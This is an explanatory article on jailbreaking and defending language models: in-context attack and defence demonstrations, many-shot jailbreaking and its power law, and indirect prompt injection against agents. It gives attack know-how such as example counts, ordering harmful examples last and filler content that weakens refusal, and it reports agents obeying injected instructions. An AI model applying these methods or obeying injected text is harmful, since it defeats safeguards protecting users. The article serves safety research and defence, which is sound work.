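# Techniques that serve both attack and defence in language model safety

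## What attackers and defenders can change in a language model

Developers of large language models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or committing fraud. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Several of the techniques behind jailbreaks can also protect against them. Most of the research has focused on four: example dialogues placed in the prompt, prompt text optimised by a search procedure, vectors added to the model's internal activations, and further training on a small dataset. Each can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals.

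### From prompt to reply

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every vector using information from earlier positions in the text. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. They exist only while the model is processing a text, and a different prompt produces different ones. The weights are the numbers that define the calculation. Training sets them, and prompts don't change them. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token of the reply from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

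Chat models usually use special tokens to mark who is speaking. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the three usual roles. System text contains the deployer's instructions, which the model learns in training to treat as authoritative. User text may contain anything, including typos and harmful requests. Assistant text is the model's side of the conversation, which training tries to improve. The model's layers still receive all three as one sequence of tokens, so a fake assistant turn can influence the model much as a real one would.

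A language model can pick up a pattern shown in its prompt with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will translate that word without instructions. An example request and reply placed in the prompt before the real request is called a demonstration, or shot.

The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how many demonstrations fit. It is counted in tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the system prompt, all messages, the tool definitions and the reply count towards the limit, which is one million tokens for the company's current Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens for that model, and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give 1,048,576 for Gemini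 4 Neon. Ackerman and Panickssery ran their experiments on a small open model within 8,192 tokens, less than a hundredth of any of these limits.

### Why refusal is a matter of probability

A model trained only to predict text from the web and books can continue almost any kind of writing, including full answers to harmful questions. In safety training, developers fine-tune this model on sample conversations in which the assistant refuses such questions, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. Both steps change the weights so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request.

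A harmful continuation remains possible, however unlikely, because the function that turns the last layer's scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, also regard a harmful share of exactly zero as unrealistic, given the complexity of language and the toxic text in training data.

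How much the remainder matters depends on how easily a prompt can enlarge it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked this out for a simplified model. They treat the distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α, the weight of the ill-behaved part, very small. By Bayes' rule, each sentence in a prompt that fits the ill-behaved part better than the well-behaved one is evidence for the ill-behaved part, and β is the average strength of that evidence per sentence. The log-odds of the ill-behaved part start near log α and rise by about β with each such sentence, so they reach even odds after roughly (1/β) log(1/α) sentences. The full theorem scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and assumes that the ill-behaved part's average score never exceeds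 some negative level γ. A prompt of length (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) is then enough to bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

The number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models. If β is 5, the odds are even after about 2.8 sentences when α is one in a million, and after about 5.5 when α is one in a trillion. Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer therefore adds fewer than three sentences to the attack.

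The result holds only if a model divides into two distinguishable parts, and nobody knows how to extract those parts from a real model. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the open model Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly, then fed text from the copy to the original. Their measurements led them to expect the original to start behaving badly after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that length. This supports the picture for mild traits such as disagreeableness, on one old model family. They also found that β was about five times smaller in the model before safety training, and they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. They add that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but a window of a million tokens gives no such protection when a few sentences are enough to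 change the model's behaviour.

### Three places to intervene, and who can reach them

Anyone who wants to change what a model does can change its prompt, its activations or its weights. Ackerman and Panickssery describe a defence for each: stripping false role markers from the user's text, adding a steering vector to the activations while the model runs, or fine-tuning the weights in advance on examples of attacks. An attacker with the necessary access could also change any of the three.

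| Party | Prompt | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Own messages | No | No |
| API customer | System prompt and conversation history | No | No |
| Fine-tuning customer | Same as an API customer | No | Indirectly, through training examples |
| Holder of open weights | Everything | Yes | Yes |
| Provider | Everything, including text added to all requests | Yes | Yes |

An API customer, meaning a developer whose software calls the model over the internet, controls more of the prompt than a chat user does. By default, the customer's software sends the entire conversation with every request, and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer may write the earlier assistant messages too. Providers can restrict this control. Customers can write the opening words of the reply with Claude models up to the 4.5 generation, but later models reject the attempt.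 Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check on the newest models. When a customer sends back a block of the model's earlier reasoning, the system verifies that everything before the block is unchanged. If anything has changed, it drops the block or returns an error. A history written by hand without reasoning blocks does not trigger the check.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. In the supervised form that Google offers, the customer supplies labelled examples, and training adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to the labels. The customer never handles the weights. In May 2026, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning. Google made fine-tuning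 of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026.

These restrictions do not apply to models with open weights. The start-up Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026 with the full weights available for download (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Organisations can fine-tune such a model on their own data and run it on their own computers, where they can also read and alter every activation.

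Researchers often label levels of access by colour, but they define the labels differently, so it is safer to state what a party can see or change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for someone who can only send queries and read outputs, "grey-box" for limited access to internals such as activations or token probabilities, and "white-box" for full access, including fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to a business that holds the logs and system prompts of a model it deploys but sees none of its internals. A fine-tuning customer fits neither scheme well because they can change the weights without seeing them.

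### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. If an attacker tries 50 requests and the judge marks 12 replies as harmful, the rate is 24%. The judge may be a person or, more often now, another language model, and its standard affects the rate. If five more replies agreed to help but contained nothing usable, the rate would be 34% (17 out of 50) under a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success.

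Success rates can also miss changes in the probability of rare replies. An attack might raise the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand, but an experimenter who samples a hundred replies would probably see no successes in either case. The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a particular reply, so a lower value means a more likely reply. Here it would fall from 13.8 to 9.2. For a reply of several tokens, the probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a negative log-likelihood of 4.6, or about 1.5 per token. The measure tracks only one fixed wording, and a model that gives that wording a low probability may still comply in other words.

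Neither number measures how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If a model refuses 18 of 200 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 9%. The harmless requests have to be ones that a model might mistake for harmful, since almost any model will answer a question about the weather. Ackerman and Panickssery tested 200 harmless prompts that look toxic, taken from the OR-Bench test set, alongside 200 prompts that a model should refuse.

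### What counts as a shared mechanism

A shared mechanism is a way of changing a model's behaviour that can serve an attacker or a defender, depending on the target behaviour t, which is either compliance with harmful requests or refusal of them. A method M is a shared mechanism if it raises the attack success rate when t = compliance and lowers it when t = refusal, with nothing else about the procedure changed. If a model already refuses every plain harmful request, the success rate on those requests cannot fall, so the defensive effect has to be tested against an existing attack. The two effects need not be equally large.

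Papers on the subject describe three different relations between attack and defence, and only some of them satisfy this definition.

The same prompt layout can push a language model towards either complying with harmful requests or refusing them. Wei and colleagues put several harmful requests, each followed by a reply, before the real request. They call this an In-Context Attack if the example replies comply and an In-Context Defense if they refuse.

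Adversarial training uses an attack to train a defence. Ackerman and Panickssery assembled long prompts in which a made-up assistant repeatedly misbehaves, added a proper reply at the end, and fine-tuned the model to produce that final reply. They used about 4,000 training examples, including ordinary conversations. The attack works through the prompt and the defence through the weights, so they are different methods, and the attack only supplies training data. Fine-tuning is a shared mechanism, because fine-tuning on harmful replies would make the model less safe. But an attack's usefulness as training data is not evidence of whether the attack can be reversed.

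In the remaining relation, attackers and defenders both change the same internal quantity. Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved parts. An attacker's text raises the weight of the ill-behaved part, and a provider's safety instructions lower it. The length of text the attacker needs grows roughly linearly with the length of the instructions. In their test on Llama 2, a default set of instructions delayed the turn to bad behaviour by about one sentence. If such a quantity exists, quite different methods could serve both attack and defence because they all act on it. This is a bigger claim than the one about opposite targets and much harder to establish, since someone has to find the quantity inside a real model. The best-known candidate is a direction in the activations that tracks refusal.

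A classifier, a separate program that screens text and blocks what it flags as harmful, has no obvious counterpart in attack, so it is a useful test of whether this broad definition covers every defence. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model comes with safety classifiers that can decline requests, while Claude Mythos 5, a limited release with the same capabilities, has none. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and also added automated checks designed to block harmful responses.

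An output classifier selects among finished replies. It does not change the model's prompt, activations or weights, or the probability of any reply, so it is not a mechanism that attack and defence share. An attacker could in principle reverse the classifier's target by collecting many replies to one request, scoring them and keeping the most harmful. But a provider's classifier is useful because it sits between the model and the reader, and an attacker's can choose only among replies that the provider's has already let through.

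## Demonstrations in the prompt: a few examples that weaken or strengthen refusal

Example dialogues are the simplest case of one method with two targets. Wei and colleagues built In-Context Attack and In-Context Defense on the same prompt layout, which for k examples and a real request x is:

[x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, x]

Attack and defence examples differ only in their replies y. A defensive example might pair a question about breaking into someone's account with two sentences declining to help. Neither side has to search for special wording. An attacker puts the examples into a message or an invented conversation history, while a deployer puts its refusals before the user's input.

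### What the examples did

With 20 harmful demonstrations, In-Context Attack succeeded on 81% of harmful requests to GPT-4. Wei and colleagues tested the defence against adversarial suffixes, which are strings that a search procedure optimises in advance and an attacker appends to a new request. Refusal examples cut the suffixes' success rate against Llama 2 from 21% to 0%. The two results come from different models facing different attacks, so they don't show whether an example helps attack or defence more.

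Wei and colleagues also tested the defence in ordinary use by timing the model and running it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions over several turns. Neither test set concentrates on harmless requests that look harmful, so over-refusal could have risen without showing up in the results. This is a real gap, because a prompt full of refusals is an obvious way to cause over-refusal. In a 2026 journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, Wei, Wang and Li recommend the attack for safety testing and the defence for deployed models.

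GPT-4 and Llama 2 are old models, and newer ones vary widely. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four open models up to 128 examples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing almost regardless of what the examples contained. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, complied much more often as the share of harmful examples rose.

### How many examples the theory requires

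Wei and colleagues explain why so few examples can be enough using the same kind of mixture as Wolf and colleagues, with weight λ on a harmful distribution P_H and 1 − λ on a safe one, P_S. The separation, Δ, is the counterpart of β, but it measures the strength of the evidence from one example instead of one sentence. If Δ is 2, a typical harmful reply is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely under P_H as under P_S.

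The argument needs three assumptions:

- The example requests are equally likely under both distributions, so only the replies carry evidence.
- Within each distribution the examples are independent, so their evidence adds up.
- Every reply separates the two distributions by at least Δ.

Under these assumptions, k harmful examples multiply the odds of P_S against P_H by at most e^(−kΔ). Let ε be the largest acceptable gap between the model's replies and purely harmful ones, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The attacker then has enough examples when

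k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

The same reasoning with refusals, where ε is the acceptable gap from purely safe replies, gives the defender's bound:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

Suppose λ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05. The attacker's bound is (0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00)/2 = 4.15, so five harmful examples are enough. The defender's is (0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00)/2 = 1.85, so two safe examples are enough.

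With λ at 0.01, the model's replies start at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 away from purely safe ones, which is already within the tolerance of 0.05. The defender in this example therefore needs no examples, so the bound of two is true but loose, and it doesn't show that the defender has an advantage. Refusal examples help only when something else in the prompt is pushing the model towards harm.

### Both kinds of example in one prompt

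That happens when a deployer's refusals and an attacker's harmful examples end up in the same context window. The theorem bounds each kind on its own, but its assumptions also cover the mixed case. Each harmful example adds about Δ to the log-odds of harm and each safe one subtracts about Δ. With h harmful and s safe examples,

log-odds of harm ≈ ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + (h − s)Δ

Only the attacker's lead, h − s, matters. With λ = 0.01 and Δ = 2 as before, the probability of a harmful reply varies with this lead as follows.

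| Harmful examples minus safe examples | Probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 | over 99% |

The outcome then depends on how many examples each side supplies, regardless of their order. If the system prompt contains ten refusals, the attacker needs ten more harmful examples to offset them, and can add them if the context window has room. To keep the figure at the original 1% against 20 harmful examples, the deployer needs 20 refusals. This assumes that a refusal is as strong evidence as a harmful answer. If it is weaker, the deployer needs more than one refusal for each of the attacker's examples.

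### Where the counting model fails

Dai and Patel's experiment is the best available check on the counting model, though they did not design it as one. They mixed harmful requests that received compliant replies with harmless requests that received helpful replies, then asked 1,404 harmful questions from three standard test sets. None of their examples was a refusal, so they did not test the attack against the defence. They also counted every non-refusal as compliance, even if the answer was useless. But their prompts can still test two predictions of the counting model. Harmless examples should have no effect, because the safe and harmful distributions would both produce an answer to a harmless question, and the order of the examples should not matter.

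Harmless examples affected compliance in three of the four models. Dai and Patel fitted the log-odds of compliance to the logarithm of one plus the number of examples of each kind. The coefficient for harmless examples was −0.20 in Gemma 4 and −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, so these examples made both models less likely to answer harmful questions. For Gemma 4, the fit implies that 32 harmless examples halve the odds of compliance and that another 32 cut them by only a further 13%. The coefficient was slightly positive in GPT-OSS-20B (+0.03) and indistinguishable from zero in OLMo 3.1 32B.

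In the counting model, every example moves the log-odds by the same amount, however many came before it. Dai and Patel's formula assumes diminishing returns, so its fit is not independent evidence that returns diminish. Diminishing returns do appear in studies with hundreds of harmful examples, where they follow a power law.

The effect of examples also depends on how the model was trained. OLMo's developers published checkpoints from several stages of its training, and Dai and Patel ran the same test on each. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests (+0.09). After the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, the effect disappeared, and it did not return in the final model. A developer can therefore change Δ through training. This has been shown in only one family of models, since few developers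 release intermediate checkpoints.

With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, the three susceptible models complied most often when the harmful ones came last. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 13 percentage points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. Harmful examples in the middle had about as little effect as those at the start, so the effect seems to depend on whether any of them are close to the real question. The examples therefore don't act as independent pieces of evidence, because their order would then make no difference. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that defensive examples also worked far better at the end of a conversation than at the start.

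The assumption that only replies carry evidence also looks wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested In-Context Defense on Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that the defence's fixed examples did not cover. The jailbreak's average success rate over three models fell only from 53.4% to 40.6%. Using four examples that refused requests containing the same jailbreak brought the average below 10%. The replies were refusals in both cases, so the improvement came from matching the requests to the attack, and the formula has no term for that.

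Example refusals do not always make a model safer. In the Skeleton Key test, the fixed examples raised the attack's success rate on Qwen from 42.9% to 48.0%. Wang, Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal that depended on the system prompt in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). One prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and the other told it that its task was to give safe answers. They added three example refusals to each and ran six known jailbreaks. On Qwen-7B-Chat, the share of safe replies rose from 94.6% to 99.1% under the first prompt but fell from 96.5% to 82.9% under the second.

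Wang and colleagues conclude that examples reinforce a role prompt but distract from a task prompt. Their evidence for the role prompt is thin. They report that example refusals raised the share of safe replies under that prompt by an average of 2.2 points, but this leaves out Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, where the share fell by 13.2 points. With that model included, the share fell by an average of 0.9 points. They also tried only one wording of each prompt. The two prompts are of similar length and sit in the same place, so it is hard to see why examples would distract from one and not the other. The safer conclusion is that a few example refusals can lower safety, and that a deployer has to test them with the actual model and system prompt.

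A deeper problem is that the single weight λ can only describe a model becoming more or less harmful overall. Dai and Patel added a fixed opening, "Answer:", to every example reply. When Llama refused the harmful request, it still copied this opening 86.9% of the time, so it had picked up the format of the examples but not their compliance. Gemma almost never copied a compliant-sounding opening when it refused. Models evidently learn several things from a set of examples, and different models combine them differently.

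The mixture is still a reasonable explanation of why a few examples can matter so much and why they can either weaken or strengthen refusal, but it is a poor guide to how many refusals a deployer should add.

### Safety examples for agents

Many models now work as agents, which read web pages, emails and files and act on a user's behalf. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this problem, because the user is innocent and the injected action may look harmless in itself. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow such an instruction because it looks legitimate.

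Demonstrations can also help in this setting. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, a 2023 benchmark paper, included them among its defences. The most striking results come from Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*. They studied agents that operate a computer from screenshots, and put fake pop-up windows on the screen that told the agent where to click. Each defensive example paired a screen containing an attack with a good response, which listed the suspicious elements before choosing an action. The researchers also added examples of screens without attacks to keep the agent from becoming too suspicious.

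Without a defence, the pop-ups succeeded against GPT-4o 58.3% of the time. An instruction to ignore pop-ups lowered this only to 53.8%, while the examples lowered it to 5.1%. Results for Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 were similar. When the examples closely matched the attack, one was enough to cut the rate to 2.2%. Two gave 4.7% and three gave 0.3%, an unevenness that Yang and colleagues attribute to chance. Examples with a different visual style or a different trick still cut the rate to 6.4%.

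The examples did little harm to performance in ordinary use. On web tasks without an attack, the agent's success rate rose from 40.3% to 45.8%, perhaps because the examples also showed it how to do the tasks. On a separate set of tasks, where the attack hides false form fields in a web page, the success rate without the attack fell from 87.7% to 84.8%.

Two features of the experiment make the defence harder to judge. First, the examples taught the agent a procedure as well as a behaviour. The pop-ups succeeded 5.7% of the time when the agent planned its action before looking for risks, but 0.3% of the time when it looked for risks first. Some of the protection therefore comes from the order of the agent's reasoning, which the mixture theory does not describe. Second, in the form-field tests, Yang and colleagues counted a step as successful if the agent decided that no option was safe. They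 did this because the agent's interface gave it no way to tell the real field from the false one, but the rule also gives a perfect score to an agent that stops working whenever it sees an attack.

They also used fixed attacks. Shi and colleagues warn that many defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks fail when those attacks are changed slightly. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested browser agents, the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of seven models. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection in response to the agent, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. These agents had no defensive examples in their prompts, so the experiment does not show that Yang and colleagues' defence would fail, but it does mean that 5.1% is not a reliable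 estimate of what a persistent attacker would achieve.

The problem persists in newer models. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), injected instructions succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time against GPT-6 family models controlling robots.

Defenders can respond to unfamiliar attacks by keeping the stock of examples up to date. Chen and colleagues store refusals in a database and retrieve the few that most resemble each incoming request. For two of the three attacks they tried, 8 to 16 examples of a new attack in a database of up to 50,000 entries were enough for the search to find them almost every time. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a similar memory for agents, which holds short general lessons from verified failures and excludes the exact text of attacks. Neither method can store anything specific to an attack until someone recognises it, so both protect less well against the first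 attacks of a new kind.

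## Many-shot jailbreaking: how the attack grows with the number of examples

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. Twenty demonstrations fit into a short prompt, but several hundred need a long context window. At the start of 2023 a window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, and by April 2024 some held a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). In the founding study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), also from Anthropic, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that the attack strengthens along a simple curve as the number of demonstrations grows, which makes it possible to say what a defence would have to change.

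### From 5 examples to 256

Anil and colleagues took their demonstrations from an unreleased model that follows instructions but has had no training to refuse. They tried the attack on harmful requests in four categories, on yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and on harmless questions, where the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user. Their main target was Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. It complied with the harmful requests at these rates:

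| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies.

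Anil and colleagues' summary, that the attack fails completely with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, slightly oversimplifies their results. Claude 2.0 still refused most violent or hateful requests at 205 examples, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. The attack worked more consistently in the other two settings. Its success rate for insults passed 50% at about eight examples and 90% at 256. On the personality questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the psychopathic answer almost every time once the prompt held around 128 examples. A yes or no answer is of little use to a criminal, so the personality results are better evidence of how easily the models pick up a pattern than of danger.

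Some of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on the same model reached 2%.

Someone seeking dangerous information usually can't supply examples of it, so it matters whether examples on other topics work. Anil and colleagues tested this with deceptive requests. Examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as a set that included deception. For most other categories, leaving out the target topic lowered the success rate somewhat, although the rate still rose with the number of examples. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a universal jailbreak. Combining the examples with another known jailbreak shortened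 the prompt needed.

### The power law

Success rates reveal little about short prompts, where they are all close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of fixed harmful replies. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

- C sets the starting level. If K is zero, C is the NLL after one example.
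- α sets how fast further examples lower the NLL. Each doubling of n divides the part above K by 2^α.
- K is the floor, the NLL that would remain after any number of examples.

When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n. On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. When K is positive, the line levels off.

To see how much each parameter matters, suppose that K is zero and the attack counts as successful when the NLL falls to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. The attack then needs C^(1/α) examples. The token counts below assume 340 tokens per example, about the average in the 205-example prompts.

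| Case | C | α | Examples needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 22,000 |
| C doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 87,000 |
| α halved | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 1.4 million |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed, and the attack still fits comfortably into a million-token window. Halving α squares the number, which makes the attack too long for the window. Raising the floor, K, could stop the attack altogether, because with K at 1.5 the probability of the reply could never exceed 22%.

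The threshold of 1 makes sense for a one-word answer. For long replies, Anil and colleagues added up the NLL of every token, and the totals were still in the hundreds at 64 examples, when Claude 2.0 already complied with up to 37% of requests. The model complied in its own words rather than reproducing the reference reply. For such requests, the law describes how quickly examples make harmful text more likely, but finding how many examples it takes for the model to comply also requires measuring success rates.

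The formula also gives an infinite NLL at n = 0. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues replace n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted number. This makes the NLL finite at n = 0 and fits the personality data better at small n, as expected with an extra parameter.

Ackerman and Panickssery later found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from a different developer, so the pattern is not specific to Anthropic's models or data.

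### Why harmless tasks follow the same curve

Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six ordinary question-answering datasets, covering trivia, logic and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also followed power laws as the number of examples grew. They took this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to a harmful pattern.

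A simplified model shows how such a curve could arise. Suppose that the early layers condense each example i into a vector vᵢ. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then averages these vectors:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n

The later layers produce the reply from this average and the final question. When the examples are chosen at random, the error in hₙ (its difference from its long-run mean) shrinks as 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel on average, so the leading effect on the expected success rate comes from the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, whether or not the examples are harmful.

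Training a model to ignore harmful examples may damage its ability to use harmless ones, such as lists of translations, if both work through the same mechanism. Customers rely on that ability whenever they show a model a few samples of the output they want. The worry is reasonable, but a shared curve is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Anil and colleagues show that a gradual loss of attention to the prompt's first token would also produce a 1/n term. The simplified model also predicts one fixed exponent, while the measured slopes differ between language models.

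Model size was one source of that difference. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. Anthropic attributes this to larger models often being better at learning from context. The models best able to help with something dangerous would then also be the easiest to attack this way. But the pattern did not hold in all of Anthropic's data. In an older family with up to 52 billion parameters, size changed only the constant term, not the slope, on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

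### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the attack's effectiveness grew with the number of examples at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the standard training that teaches models to refuse. Training made harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but extra examples still weakened the model's resistance at about the same rate.

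The researchers then trained the model directly against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with up to ten examples and varied whether the example questions, the example answers and the final question were harmful. In all eight combinations, they trained the model to give a harmless reply. They then tested it on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, but the slope for harmful examples barely changed.

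After enough training, adding more harmless examples no longer made a harmless reply more likely, because the model already gave such replies without them. Adding harmful examples still made harmful replies more likely.

Reinforcement learning gave much the same result. The team trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replacing the usual harmful requests with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. The intercept rose and the slope didn't change. They also checked whether the model had merely become more confident in general, which would lower the probability of any reply it didn't favour. This explained only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

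A higher intercept still has some value. In the worked example, a window of a million tokens holds about 2,900 examples, so training would have to raise C from 8 to about 54 before the attack needed more examples than the window can hold. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited window, but they object that an attacker can lower the intercept again by adding another jailbreak, and that windows keep growing.

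The conclusion that training only delays the attack is broader than the experiments support. The prompts contained ten examples in training and 30 in testing, a tiny fraction of what a long context window can hold, and the team tried only a few training recipes. They say a qualitatively different recipe might work, and later experiments did flatten the slope. In the meantime, Anthropic had more success with screening and modifying prompts than with training.

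### Length or content

The power law relates the attack's growth to the number of examples, but more examples also make the prompt longer, and long prompts might weaken refusal whatever they contain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material, ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful requests, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. In most of their tests, the prompt also opened with an instruction to ignore safety rules, so those results combine two attacks.

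Their best evidence that length matters comes from prompts with the same number of examples but different amounts of text. With 128 harmful examples, the attack on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 92% of the time when the examples were long enough to fill the context window, 4% with shorter examples and 2% with the shortest. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 70B were 88%, 4% and 68%, a pattern that neither the length nor the number of examples explains.

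Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor. Their results at a fixed length of about 128,000 tokens, again with the added instruction, don't support such a strong claim:

| What filled the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 87% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50% | 68% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 71% | 33% |
| Nonsense laid out as questions and answers | 10% | 76% |
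| Essays | 68% | 15% |
| Continuous nonsense | 18% | 95% |

The attack does not require harmful examples. But at the same length, its success rate on Llama ranged from 15% to 95% depending on the content, and the content that worked best on Llama was among the least effective on Qwen. Both length and content affect success, but nobody can yet predict how they will do so for a new model.

With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, harmful examples had little effect until the context window was almost full. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 10% of requests at 256 examples and 92% at 512, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 4% to 78%. A jump that sudden looks more like a model failing near the limit of the text it can handle than steady learning from examples. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) supports this reading, since the agents it tested performed much worse by the time prompts reached about 100,000 tokens,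 even with context windows of over a million. However, refusal rates changed unpredictably as the prompts grew, and rose in some models. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that long harmless text reduced refusals far more than it reduced general ability, so a general decline is probably not the whole explanation.

Kim and colleagues' results also complicate the finding about model size. With 512 harmful examples and the ordinary instruction, the attack's success rate fell with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 92% at 7 billion parameters to 22% at 14 billion and 4% at 72 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, it rose from 0% at 8 billion to 78% at 70 billion. Whether a larger model is easier to attack seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

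Training may also explain the zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Meta, its developer, reported using supervised fine-tuning to improve resistance to many-shot attacks. Before instruction training, the model was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. Afterwards, it was more vulnerable to long prompts of harmless examples, so Meta's training apparently taught it to resist harmful examples in particular.

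In the same model, the NLL of harmful replies fell steadily as Kim and colleagues added examples, but the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. The NLL is therefore a limited measure of the attack, because it can follow the power law even when the attack doesn't work.

### When more examples stop helping

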